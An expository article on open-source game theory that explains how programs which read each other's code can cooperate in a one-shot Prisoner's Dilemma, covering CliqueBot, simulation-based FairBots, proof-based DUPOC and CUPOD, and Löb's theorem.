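# What counts as provocation when programs read each other's code

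## Retaliation when programs read each other and play once

Open-source game theory is the study of games between agents that can inspect each other's decision procedures before they act. The agents are usually computer programs that can read each other's source code, but *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) also considers human institutions, such as a company that reads another company's bylaws. Much of the research studies the Prisoner's Dilemma and looks for programs that cooperate with each other but that a defector cannot exploit. Such a program must be ready to defect in response to something about its opponent. Over many rounds it can respond to an earlier defection, but when the game is played once there is none, so the programmer has to choose what else counts as provocation.

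### One round of the Prisoner's Dilemma

Two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. Suppose the payoffs are as follows, with the row player's payoff first in each cell.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Player defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A shorter way to write the table is to let $c_i$ be 1 if player $i$ cooperates and 0 if it defects. With $j$ as the other player, player $i$'s payoff is then

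$$u_i = 3c_j - c_i$$

A player that cooperates raises the other player's payoff by 3 and lowers its own by 1. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if neither does, each gets 0. If only one cooperates, it gets −1 and the other gets 3.

If $c_j$ does not depend on $c_i$, the formula gives the usual argument for defecting: a player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Two players who reason this way get 0 each when they could have had 2 each. But if a player's cooperation raises the probability that the other cooperates by $\Delta$, the player gains $3\Delta - 1$ on average by cooperating, which is positive when $\Delta$ exceeds one third. Repeating the game can create such a dependence, and so can letting the players read each other's source code.

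### Provocation in Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program played every other program for many rounds. In each round, both players got 3 points if they both cooperated and 1 if they both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got 0. Anatol Rapoport's entry, Tit for Tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It won the first tournament, which had 14 entries, and the second, which had 63.

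In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod attributes successful play to four properties. A program should avoid unnecessary conflict by cooperating as long as the other does, be provocable when the other defects without cause, forgive after it has responded, and behave clearly enough for the other player to adapt. He had started out believing that one should be slow to anger, but to his surprise he concluded from the tournaments that a quick response works better, because an unanswered defection suggests to the other side that defecting works.

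Tester, an entry in the second tournament, defected on the first move to find out how its opponent would react. If the opponent ever retaliated, Tester went back to cooperating and played Tit for Tat from then on. If not, it soon settled into defecting every other round. Tit for Tat retaliated immediately, which ended the probing. Tit for Two Tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, never retaliated because Tester never defected twice in a row.

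A program's *trigger* is the fact about an opponent that makes the program defect where it would otherwise cooperate. In Axelrod's setting, the trigger is an act that has already happened, the response comes one round later, and the match leaves time to repair the damage if the response was too harsh. Even so, retaliation can lower both programs' scores. In the first tournament, a program called Joss played like Tit for Tat but with an occasional extra defection. Against Tit for Tat, one such defection set off a run of alternating reprisals, and a second locked both programs into mutual defection after round 25. After 200 rounds, Tit for Tat had 236 points and Joss had 241. Each would have scored 600 if both had cooperated throughout.

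It is now doubtful how far Tit for Tat's success generalises. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran code of the 63 strategies running again and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit for Tat won about 63% of the runs, and a more elaborate variant by Otto Borufsen won most of the rest. But the field suited Tit for Tat, since the programs cooperated 75% of the time on average and many entrants, who knew the first result, had written programs that would work well with it. When the researchers added 209 strategies from a modern library, Tit for Tat did not make the top 16. When they instead flipped 1% of the moves at random in the original field, it dropped out of the top ten. Knight (2025), in a blog post of the same title, calls it a mistake to generalise from Axelrod's tournament.

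This supports provocability more than it supports Tit for Tat. According to Knight and colleagues, one of the principles that fit the winners of the enlarged tournament is to be provocable in short matches and generous in noisy ones. In a single round, the shortest possible match, nobody can follow this advice literally because there is no earlier move to retaliate against.

### Programs that read each other

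*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gave the one-shot problem its standard form. It starts from John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare. In a *program game*, each player submits a program, which receives the other program's source code as input and picks an action once. The two actions determine the payoffs as in an ordinary game. If $A(B)$ is the action that program $A$ returns when given the code of $B$, the outcome is the pair $(A(B), B(A))$. The programs must halt, so Tennenholtz uses a small language without loops.

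A *program equilibrium* is a pair of submitted programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one. It is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs.

The simplest programs ignore their input. *CooperateBot* always cooperates and *DefectBot* always defects. Two DefectBots are a program equilibrium because $c_j$ is 0 against DefectBot, so no replacement can earn more than 0. Two CooperateBots are not, since either player could switch to DefectBot and raise their payoff from 2 to 3. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium when programs can read each other's code. Readable code also makes better equilibria possible, but only if each program acts differently on different inputs, so that a player who switches to DefectBot loses the other side's cooperation.

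Provocability has to change its meaning here, because both programs return their actions without having observed the other's, so neither can respond to a defection after it happens. Each program has only its opponent's text. It can try to predict the opponent's action, by running the code or proving a theorem about it, or it can react to some feature of the text itself. Either way, it reacts to something that comes before the defection, and the punishment falls in the same round as the defection, if there is one.

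Punishment also deters differently in a one-shot game. Tit for Tat's reply in the second round could change what Tester did later in the match, but a one-shot game has no later rounds for a defection to influence. The program's readiness to defect can still deter, because the opponent can read it in the code and the opponent's author can take it into account when deciding what to submit.

### The oldest trigger: code that is not identical

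The earliest proposal treats any difference between the two texts as a provocation:

```
if opponent_code == my_code:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this program *CliqueBot*, because it cooperates only with the clique of its own copies. They trace it to McAfee's work of 1984 and Howard's of 1988, with Tennenholtz reproducing the result in 2004. What Howard actually built was a recogniser. As van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013) point out in an article that is also called *Program equilibrium*, he wrote a BASIC program that prints "Same Program" when it receives a copy of itself and "Different Program" otherwise. (A program can refer to its own text without containing an endless series of copies. Programmers call the technique quining.)

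CliqueBot draws on an older argument for cooperating, which Howard discussed. If two players are equally rational and in the same position, each can infer that the other will make the same choice. Then only mutual cooperation and mutual defection are possible, and mutual cooperation is better for both. Whether similarity between two reasoners is enough to support that inference is controversial. CliqueBot avoids the controversy by checking whether its opponent's code is identical to its own, since two copies of a deterministic program with the same input must return the same action.

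It is an equilibrium for both players to submit CliqueBot. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player submits any other program, the texts no longer match, so the remaining CliqueBot defects and $c_j = 0$. The deviating player then gets $-c_i$, which is at most 0, so neither player gains by switching. CliqueBot is also *unexploitable*, which is Barasz and colleagues' term for a program that never cooperates while its opponent defects. It cooperates only with its own copy, which also cooperates.

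The weakness appears as soon as one programmer adds a comment, which the computer skips when it runs the program. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses this example. The plain version, $A$, reads the commented version, $A'$, finds an extra line and defects. $A'$ reads $A$, finds a line missing and defects too. Both players get 0, although the two programs follow the same rule. The programmer who wrote $A'$ can't fix this alone. If $A'$ had a special clause to cooperate with $A$, the texts would still differ, so $A$ would still defect and that programmer would get −1. Two programs that follow the same rule also defect against each other if one is in C++ and the other is in Python, because their texts differ.

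So the trigger responds to departures from an agreed text, not to defection itself. Tennenholtz's second theorem shows that text comparison can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what it could secure if the other side did its worst, which is 0 in this game. Suppose that under the shared text player 1 always cooperates, player 2 cooperates on the toss of a fair coin, and either defects if the texts differ. Player 1 gets 3 × ½ − 1 = 0.5 on average and player 2 gets 3 − ½ = 2.5. Player 2 defects against a cooperator half the time, but the trigger does not fire because the texts match. It would fire if player 1 submitted a text with more even terms. Player 1 cannot gain by changing its text, since any change brings its payoff down to 0 or below.

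### False alarms, misses and needless conflict

A *false alarm* occurs when a trigger fires on a program that would otherwise have cooperated, and a *miss* occurs when it fails to fire on a program that then defects against a cooperator. The worst result of false alarms is *needless conflict*, in which two programs defect against each other even though both would have cooperated with a cooperator.

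The two versions of CliqueBot that differ by a comment are in needless conflict. The same mismatch sets off both triggers, and if the author deletes the comment, both programs cooperate. CliqueBot counts as prepared to cooperate with a cooperator because it cooperates with one, its own copy. DefectBot and CliqueBot also defect against each other, but that conflict is not needless because DefectBot cooperates with nobody.

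A miss lowers its victim's payoff by 1, from 0 to −1, while needless conflict lowers each side's by 2. A false alarm can even raise a player's payoff. CliqueBot's trigger fires on CooperateBot, which cooperates regardless, so CliqueBot's player gets 3 and CooperateBot's gets −1. Some would call this good play. Barasz and colleagues quote the game theorist Ken Binmore, who held that rational behaviour should include the capacity to exploit an opponent's bad play. Here "false alarm" means only that the trigger fired on a program that was doing no harm, whether or not exploiting it was good play.

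Suppose a share $q$ of opponents cooperate exactly when they meet cooperation, and the rest always defect. A program that cooperates with all of them gets $2q - (1 - q) = 3q - 1$ on average, and a program that defects against all of them gets 0. If the program cannot tell the two groups apart, cooperating with everyone is better whenever $q$ is above one third. This calculation takes the opponents as given, but the people who write them know what program they will face, and the best submission against a program that always cooperates is DefectBot, which earns 3. A trigger therefore has to work against the programs people would write once they knew about it, as well as those already in circulation.

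A trigger for retaliation can be judged by which programs it catches, which it punishes by mistake, and how a defecting program could be written to evade it. CliqueBot catches every defector, because a program that would act differently from CliqueBot must have different code. A defector could evade it only by showing one text and running another, which the rules of the program game forbid. But CliqueBot also retaliates against every other program that isn't an exact copy of itself, including those that would have cooperated.

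An author could relax the exact-copy requirement with a list of acceptable texts. Barasz and colleagues consider this and find it still brittle. The author must list only programs that will cooperate in return, and so has to make every judgement about whom to trust before the game, outside the program. Nakayama, an economist at Keio University, proposed a "kinship-recognizing program", which extends Howard's recogniser from exact copies to programs that stand in a formal equivalence relation to it. This widens the clique, but membership still depends on what kind of program the opponent is, not on a prediction of what it will do.

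Other repairs predict the opponent's action instead of comparing texts. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, describe Tennenholtz's equilibria as very brittle and study programs that run their opponents. This approach treats two programs alike if they act alike, even if their comments differ. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, compares one such program to Tit for Tat, with the opponent's simulated action replacing its move in the last round. Critch and colleagues use programs that search for formal proofs about the opponent's code.

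## A simulated reply that defects

The simplest program that retaliates against a simulated defection takes one line:

```
return opponent(my_code)
```

The program runs the opponent's code with its own code as input and plays whatever action the opponent's code returns. It cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot. It would also work if one player submitted it openly and the other chose a program afterwards, because the second player would do best to cooperate. But as Oesterheld told the podcaster Daniel Filan in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, it fails when both players submit it. The first program runs the second, which runs the first, and so on, so neither ever returns an action.

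### Ending the regress

Oesterheld solved this by having the program occasionally cooperate without looking at its opponent. He calls the result the *ε-grounded FairBot*, where ε (epsilon) is a small probability such as 0.1:

```
with probability ε:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    return opponent(my_code)
```

Suppose two copies of this program meet. Each has one chance in ten of cooperating at once, and otherwise it runs the other, which follows the same rule. Each layer of simulation has the same chance of ending the chain, so the chain ends with probability 1. The last layer cooperates, the layer above copies that action, and so on up to the real program. The two programs therefore always cooperate.

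The drawback is running time. The chain contains (1 − ε)/ε simulations on average, which is 9 when ε is 0.1 and 99 when ε is 0.01. Filan thought this wasteful. Oesterheld agreed, but suggested that a clever compiler could recognise two such programs and work out the result without running the whole chain.

The ε-grounded FairBot responds to a defection in the simulated run, not to a difference between the programs' texts. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, showed that it also cooperates with several programs that search for proofs about their opponents instead of running them. It still ends up in needless conflict with CliqueBot. CliqueBot defects in the simulation, so the ε-grounded FairBot defects too, unless it happens to cooperate without running the simulation. The false alarm is CliqueBot's, because the ε-grounded FairBot correctly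 predicted a defection.

### What a defector can gain

Let $q$ be the probability that the opponent cooperates when it receives the ε-grounded FairBot's code. The ε-grounded FairBot cooperates without looking with probability $\epsilon$, and it copies a cooperative reply with probability $(1-\epsilon)q$. The opponent therefore earns on average

$$3\left[\epsilon + (1-\epsilon)q\right] - q = 3\epsilon + q(2 - 3\epsilon)$$

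If ε is below two thirds, the opponent's expected payoff rises with $q$, so it does best by always cooperating, which earns it 2. When ε is 0.1, DefectBot earns only 0.3. Oesterheld gives the equilibrium for any ε up to and including two thirds, at which point the opponent is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. The two players can use different values of ε, as long as at least one value is above zero.

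The ε-grounded FairBot is slightly exploitable because it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, and so loses ε on average. An opponent that cooperates with probability $q$ outscores it by $4\epsilon(1-q)$ on average. A smaller ε reduces this loss but makes the chain of simulations longer.

Opponents that randomise cause a different error. Suppose the opponent tosses a fair coin to choose its move each time it runs. The simulation and the real game use different tosses, so the ε-grounded FairBot sometimes defects against an opponent that cooperates and sometimes cooperates with one that defects. FairBot still rewards cooperation on average. With ε at 0.1, the coin-tosser earns 1.15, less than the 2 it would get by always cooperating.

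### Importing strategies from repeated games

The ε-grounded FairBot plays Tit for Tat over imaginary rounds, and its opening move is to cooperate without running the opponent. Oesterheld extends this to other two-player games, using any repeated-game strategy that depends only on the opponent's last move. With probability ε, the program plays that strategy's opening move. Otherwise it runs the opponent and responds to the simulated action as the strategy would. He proves that such programs inherit properties of the strategies they come from. One of these, he told Filan, is how much an opponent can exploit them. In a game with several degrees of cooperation, a program could reply a little more cooperatively than its opponent, rather than copying it, and so move towards a better outcome.

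Other familiar strategies need more than the opponent's last move. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its own last move if the opponent cooperated and switches if the opponent defected, so it also needs its own last move. Grim trigger defects forever after a single defection, so it needs the whole history. A program could get this information by running more simulations, but then each simulation would start several others and they might never finish.

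### When simulations multiply

The same problem arises with three players if each program tries to simulate both of the others. If it does so with probability 1 − ε, each run starts 2(1 − ε) new runs on average. With ε = 0.1, the real program starts an average of 1.8 simulations, which start 3.24 more, which in turn start another 5.8.

Cooper and colleagues show that such a program may never finish. Let $h$ be the probability that it does. Either it stops at once, or it starts two simulations that must both finish, so

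$$h = \epsilon + (1-\epsilon)h^2$$

This equation has two solutions, 1 and $\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)$. When ε is below one half, the probability of finishing is at most the second solution, which is one in nine when ε is 0.1. An ε above one half would avoid the problem, but then more than half the time the program would act without looking at the other program.

One remedy is to simulate only one of the other players, picked at random, and copy the result. Cooper and colleagues work this out for a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which a cooperator adds 1 to everyone's payoff, including its own, and a defector keeps 2 for itself instead. Suppose player 1 defects with probability $q$ while players 2 and 3 use the copying program. Let $p$ be the probability that player 2 defects, which by symmetry is also player 3's. Player 2 simulates each of the others with probability $(1-\epsilon)/2$, so

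$$p = \frac{1-\epsilon}{2}(q + p), \quad\text{which gives}\quad p = \frac{1-\epsilon}{1+\epsilon}\,q$$

Player 1 gains 1 by defecting and loses 1 for each other player that defects, so its average gain is $q - 2p$. When ε is at most one third, this gain is zero or less, so full cooperation is an equilibrium.

Copying works here because a defection hurts everyone, so no program has to find out who defected first. In another of Cooper and colleagues' games, the punisher does need to know who defected first. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3 points, or defect and take 8 for themselves. Player 1 can fine either of them 3 points, which go to the other. A defector gains 5 points, so the fine deters it only if the other player also retaliates, which takes away another 3. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees a defection, it cannot tell whether player 2 defected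 first or is retaliating because player 3 defected in a simulation further down. If it fines the wrong player, the points go to the one who defected first. Cooper and colleagues show that programs limited to one simulation at a time cannot solve this problem by changing whom they simulate or how often.

### Making the simulations stop together

The solution is to coordinate when the simulations stop. Every program receives the same long list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many come before the first number below ε. If the count is zero, the program plays its opening move.

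Suppose the count is 3. The program first runs every player's program, including its own, on the list with the first three numbers removed. The next number is below ε, so these simulated programs all play their opening moves. Then it runs them all with only two numbers removed. Their count is now 1, so they respond to the opening moves. Finally it runs them with one number removed, and they respond to the two earlier rounds. The real program now has a history of three simulated rounds and can apply any repeated-game strategy to it, including grim trigger. The history also shows who defected first. A simulated program cannot determine how many rounds come after its own, so it cannot detect that it is being simulated.

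Cooper and colleagues prove that equilibria with these programs can reach nearly the same range of payoffs that Tennenholtz obtained by comparing texts, without requiring the programs to be identical. The simulations still multiply from round to round, and for small ε the average running time is infinite. But most of the simulations are duplicates, so a program that stores its results can finish in a reasonable time. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure*, also make the simulations stop together, using a shared device that signals when programs at the same depth should stop.

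The players have to agree on more than with the original ε-grounded FairBot. They need a common source of random numbers, and the match with a repeated game is exact only if they all use the same ε. If they choose different values, the programs still halt, but their behavior is harder to predict.

Private randomness is also a new source of false alarms. If a simulated program uses its own random numbers, the others receive a marker in place of its action, and the programs in Cooper and colleagues' proof punish it for this. But a program might have a harmless reason to randomise privately. Oesterheld gave Filan the example of choosing a password, and accepted that punishment might be unnecessary in games where private randomness can do little harm.

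### Hiding a defection in chance

If the players have no common list, each program has to simulate with its own random numbers, which may not match those the opponent will use in the real game. Cooper and colleagues illustrate the consequence with three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. If one or two defect, each defector gets 14 and the rest get nothing. If all three defect, only the first two in numerical order get 14. A pirate can also hire a lawyer, but enforcing a fair split takes two lawyers and leaves each pirate with 9.

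Suppose pirate 1's program uses its random numbers to defect three quarters of the time. Each of the other two simulates it and catches a defection at most three quarters of the time. Checking more simulated rounds doesn't help, because pirate 1 can base its choice on a number that stays the same in every round another pirate simulates. The other two also catch defections independently of each other, so they often fail to hire lawyers together. If they respond to a defection by hiring lawyers, pirate 1 still averages 10.75 gold pieces, and if they respond by defecting, it averages about 10.66. Both are more than the 10 it would get by cooperating.

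Cooper and colleagues extend this result to every program that uses its opponents' code only by running it, under a mild condition that rules out deliberately looping forever. So without shared randomness, simulation cannot sustain everything that text comparison can. This limit does not apply to the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects, one for each player's action. In such games, private random numbers are enough to sustain any feasible payoffs that are better for each player than the worst the others could force on it. The game with the fines also has this form, and its players can sustain full cooperation if ε is below one sixth.

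In some games, a second simulation makes occasional defection unprofitable. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, who receives double and can keep all $6 or return $4. Suppose player 1 sends the money if a single simulation of player 2 returns the $4. Player 2 could then keep everything a quarter of the time. It would receive the money three quarters of the time and make $3 on average when it did, so it would earn $2.25 on average instead of the $2 it gets by always returning the $4. If player 1 instead runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if both return the $4, keeping everything a quarter of the time earns player 2 only about $1.69. The second simulation causes no regress because player 2's program can return the $4 without simulating anyone.

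### Would the opponent exploit a cooperator?

*A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post from August 2026, tries to avoid nested simulation. Instead of predicting what its opponent will do, a program would check whether the opponent is *nice*, meaning that it would not try to exploit a program that it believed would cooperate. The program would then cooperate with nice opponents and defect against the rest. A program that follows this rule is itself nice, because it defects only against programs that would have exploited it. Two such programs should therefore cooperate if each can establish that the other is nice.

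In the post's first test, a program runs its opponent against CooperateBot and cooperates if the opponent does. The ε-grounded FairBot passes after two nested calls, but a defector can pass too. The post's example of such a defector runs its opponent without the code that the opponent expects as input, and copies the result. CooperateBot ignores its input, so it cooperates, and the defector cooperates with it. The testing program crashes when it tries to run the missing code, and the defector responds to a crash by defecting. The defector therefore cooperates during the test and defects in the real game, where it gets 3 and the testing program gets −1. Running the test differently would not help, because the defector can always read its opponent's code and detect that it is facing CooperateBot rather than the testing program.

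A test against CooperateBot can work if CooperateBot might also be the real opponent. Oesterheld described such a scheme to Filan. A player picks a program at random from a list. The first is CooperateBot, the second cooperates if its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot, the third cooperates if its opponent cooperates with the second, and so on. An opponent that meets CooperateBot cannot tell whether this is the real game or a simulation run by the second program. If it defects against any program on the list, its real opponent may be the next program, which would defect in return. With the payoffs used here, this risk deters it if each program is at least a third as likely to be picked as the one before.

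### Editing the opponent's code

The second test in *A failed solution to open-source game theory* analyses the opponent's code without running it. The test replaces every call to the testing program with the answer "cooperate" and checks whether the edited code can still defect. A nice program should defect only because a simulation has returned a defection, so the edited version should never defect. The ε-grounded FairBot passes easily, since after the edit it cooperates on both branches. The analysis is also simpler than an ordinary proof about an opponent because the edited code no longer refers to the testing program.

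But the edit can make a defector look nice. The post gives the example of a program that checks how its opponent would treat DefectBot, cooperates if the result is "cooperate", and otherwise defects. The testing program would defect against DefectBot, so this program defects in the real game. The edit changes the result to "cooperate", so the edited copy takes the cooperating branch, which the program never reaches in the real game, and passes the test.

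The post's remedy is to replace only the calls that check how the testing program would treat this particular opponent. The call about DefectBot then stays unchanged, and the defector fails. The analysis also has to assume that the opponent is facing the testing program, so that a check for DefectBot returns false. The remedy works only if the rules restrict how programs are written. Otherwise, a defector could escape the edit by giving the testing program another name and calling it by that name.

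Even with these repairs, the test fails when the program using it faces its own copy. The test searches for calls in which the opponent runs the testing program, but the copy contains none, because it also edits and analyses code instead of running it. The edit therefore changes nothing, the analysis cannot establish what the copy will do, and both programs defect. Even CliqueBot avoids this needless conflict between identical programs.

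To repair this, the test would have to detect when the opponent is analysing the testing program and treat the result as "cooperate". The copy analyses an edited version of its opponent, so this rule would have to cover edited versions too. But a defector could then edit the testing program so that it always defects, analyse that version, and defect in response. The test would replace the result of that analysis with "cooperate" and approve the defector. The post offers no solution, and it also describes a problem with programs that pass the test but run out of time in the real game.

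Both tests let defectors through because something that affects the defector's choice differs between the test and the real game. In the first test it is the code of the defector's opponent, and in the second it is the answer to a call. The ε-grounded FairBot avoids this by giving its own code to the simulated opponent, as in the real game. A deterministic opponent must then act the same way both times, and one that randomises can differ only by chance. But the simulated opponent must also be free to run the ε-grounded FairBot in turn, which brings back the nested simulation that the post was meant to remove.

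## Proof of defection or missing proof of cooperation

A program can also predict its opponent's action by proving a theorem about the opponent's code instead of running it. With CooperateBot this is easy, because its only instruction is to cooperate. Barasz and colleagues used this idea to build *FairBot*, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. FairBot looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Peano arithmetic can also express statements about programs, since one can encode any text as a number.

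FairBot has no limit on the length of its proofs, so its search never ends when there is no proof to find. Critch and colleagues study versions that always finish. These go through every string of up to $k$ characters in alphabetical order and check whether it is a valid proof of the statement in question. Two of them have opposite defaults:

```
CUPOD:
    if some proof of at most k characters shows
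       that the opponent defects against CUPOD:
        defect
    else:
        cooperate

DUPOC:
    if some proof of at most k characters shows
       that the opponent cooperates with DUPOC:
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

*CUPOD* ("Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection") defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent defects. *DUPOC* ("Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation"), which is FairBot with a limit on proof length, defects if it finds no proof that its opponent cooperates.

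### What each default guarantees

A proof system is *sound* if everything it proves is true. With a sound system, CUPOD never exploits its opponent, because it defects only after proving that the opponent defects. Likewise, DUPOC cannot be exploited, because it cooperates only after proving that its opponent cooperates. Both guarantees hold against every opponent and for every $k$.

But when the limit $k$ on proof length is too small, CUPOD can miss a defection and cooperate, while DUPOC can raise a false alarm and defect against a cooperator. Critch and colleagues give the example of CUPOD against DefectBot when $k$ is 10. DefectBot defects, but no proof of this fits in ten characters, so CUPOD finds none and cooperates. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects. DUPOC likewise defects against CooperateBot if $k$ is too small.

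When $k$ is large and each program meets its own copy, DUPOC reaches mutual cooperation and CUPOD does not. Many of the paper's readers expected the opposite, since CUPOD looks like the nicer of the two.

### Why two DUPOCs cooperate

Suppose DUPOC plays against a copy of itself. Each program cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates. It seems that any such proof would have to contain another proof, which would contain another, without end. No finite proof could do that, so one would expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect.

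Most people who hear the question reason this way. Critch and colleagues put it to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several presentations, giving them about five minutes to discuss it in small groups. About 95% predicted that the program would defect. Critch had earlier asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them either gave the wrong answer or argued invalidly for the right one, for instance by saying that the programs will cooperate because it would be better for them. Critch also got it wrong at first. These polls were informal, but they suggest that a programmer's intuition is a poor guide to what such a trigger will do.

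The correct answer comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a formal system can prove the statement "if this system proves $p$, then $p$ is true". Löb's theorem says that the system can then prove $p$ itself. In symbols,

$$\text{if } \vdash (\Box p \to p), \text{ then } \vdash p$$

Here $\vdash p$ means that the system proves $p$, and $\Box p$ is the statement, in the system's own language, that a proof of $p$ exists. The theorem applies to Peano arithmetic and systems that extend it.

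Löb's theorem does not make every statement provable, and Critch uses the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unproven conjecture, to show why. If a system could prove the statement "if this system can prove the hypothesis, then the hypothesis is true", then by Löb's theorem it could also prove the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis were false. So a sound system cannot in general prove that its own proofs are reliable.

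With FairBot, however, the conditional follows from the code. Let $p$ be the statement that FairBot cooperates with its own copy.

1. FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent cooperates with it.
2. Its opponent is a copy of itself, so a proof of $p$ would make it cooperate, and $p$ would be true.
3. Peano arithmetic can establish this by following the code, so it proves $\Box p \to p$.
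4. By Löb's theorem, it also proves $p$.

FairBot's search therefore succeeds, and both copies cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this in an unpublished draft. The logician Raymond Smullyan told a story with the same structure, about a cure that works if the patient believes in it. A patient who knows this and reasons as Löb's theorem describes will come to believe in the cure, so it will work.

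The proof of Löb's theorem avoids the endless nesting by using a sentence that refers to itself. A standard technique in logic produces a sentence $\Psi$ for which the system proves

$$\Psi \leftrightarrow (\Box\Psi \to p)$$

For the two FairBots, $\Psi$ amounts to "if this sentence has a proof, the programs cooperate". The argument then takes four steps:

1. Suppose $\Psi$ has a proof. Then $\Box\Psi \to p$ has one too, because it is equivalent to $\Psi$. The system can also verify the proof of $\Psi$, which gives a proof of $\Box\Psi$. Together these give a proof of $p$, so the system proves $\Box\Psi \to \Box p$.
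2. By assumption the system also proves $\Box p \to p$, so it proves $\Box\Psi \to p$.
3. That statement is equivalent to $\Psi$, so the system has now proved $\Psi$.
4. Since $\Psi$ has a proof, the system can prove $\Box\Psi$, and with step 2 it proves $p$.

This argument is finite, and at no point does it simulate one program inside another.

DUPOC needs more than this, because a proof that exists might be longer than $k$ characters. Critch therefore proved a bounded version of the theorem, in which $\Box_k p(k)$ means that $p(k)$ has a proof of at most $k$ characters. If the system proves that, for every $k$, $\Box_k p(k)$ implies $p(k)$, then it also proves $p(k)$ for every $k$ above some threshold $\hat{k}$. The proof is short enough for DUPOC to find because a single argument of fixed length covers all these values of $k$. Applying that argument to a particular $k$ mainly requires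 writing the number down, and even a trillion takes only 13 digits. As $k$ grows, the limit of $k$ characters soon exceeds the length of the proof.

Let $p(k)$ be the statement that DUPOC with limit $k$ cooperates with its own copy. The code makes $\Box_k p(k)$ imply $p(k)$, so for large $k$ both programs find a proof of $p(k)$ and cooperate, and each player gets 2. The pair is also a program equilibrium, because a player could get more than 2 only by defecting while DUPOC cooperates, and DUPOC is unexploitable.

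### Cooperation between different texts

CliqueBot also cooperates with its own copy, but DUPOC does not need the two texts to be the same. Barasz and colleagues show this with two separate implementations of FairBot. Let $A$ be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and $B$ the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The programs' code gives $\Box A \to B$ and $\Box B \to A$. A proof of both statements would contain a proof of each, so both programs would cooperate. So $\Box(A \wedge B)$ implies $A \wedge B$, and Löb's theorem gives $A \wedge B$.

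The programs can be in different languages and can even search for proofs in different formal systems. One version of FairBot might assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent while another assumes that it is inconsistent, and the two would still cooperate. The two systems need to share a core of reasoning.

Critch proved a similar result for programs that can search only for proofs of limited length. His condition is roughly that each program cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other cooperates, with some extra proof length allowed for longer opponents. Any two programs that meet this condition cooperate if their limits are large enough, even if the limits differ. They still cooperate if a comment is added to one of them, a change that would make two CliqueBots defect.

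To get DUPOC's cooperation, an opponent must cooperate and also be *legible*, meaning that DUPOC can establish its behaviour within the proof limit. A programmer who wants that cooperation therefore has a reason to write code that is easy to analyse.

### Why two CUPODs defect

The same argument applies to CUPOD with cooperation and defection swapped. Let $p(k)$ now be the statement that CUPOD with limit $k$ defects against its own copy. If CUPOD finds a proof of this within its limit, it defects, so $\Box_k p(k)$ again implies $p(k)$. By the bounded theorem, the proof exists for large $k$, so both programs find it and defect.

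Each CUPOD has made a correct prediction, and neither has exploited the other. Yet their mutual defection is needless, because CUPOD cooperates with CooperateBot and would have cooperated with its copy if neither had found a proof of defection. Soundness guarantees that the predicted defection will happen, but not that it would have happened without the prediction.

DUPOC defects by default and CUPOD cooperates by default, but a default applies only when the program's search for a proof fails. When a program meets its copy and the limit is large, the search succeeds, so two DUPOCs cooperate and two CUPODs defect. When the limit is too small to hold the proof, the defaults apply, so two DUPOCs defect and two CUPODs cooperate.

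Two CUPODs are not a program equilibrium either. Each player gets 0 but could get 2 by switching to CooperateBot, since CUPOD never defects against a program that cooperates. A player could do better still with a program whose defection CUPOD can't prove.

### DUPOC against CUPOD

DUPOC is such a program. Critch and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that DUPOC would defect against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperated, but they could not prove it. The two programs look like mirror images, which suggests that they should take opposite actions. DUPOC cannot cooperate with a defector, so it would have to be the one that defects. This argument falls short of a proof because swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in the programs does not swap them in the system that checks the proofs, so a statement about cooperation might have a short proof while its mirror image had only a long one.

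Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, solved this by specifying a proof system that treats the two actions alike. They add two symbols to Peano arithmetic, one for each action. A new axiom states that one of the symbols stands for 0 and the other for 1, without fixing which is which. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Take any valid proof and exchange the two action symbols throughout. The result is a valid proof of the exchanged statement, and it has the same length.
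2. The same exchange turns DUPOC into CUPOD with the same limit. It also turns the statement that DUPOC tries to prove, "CUPOD cooperates with DUPOC", into the one that CUPOD tries to prove, "DUPOC defects against CUPOD".
3. So either both searches succeed or both fail.
4. If both succeeded, DUPOC would cooperate and CUPOD would defect, which is impossible because DUPOC is unexploitable.
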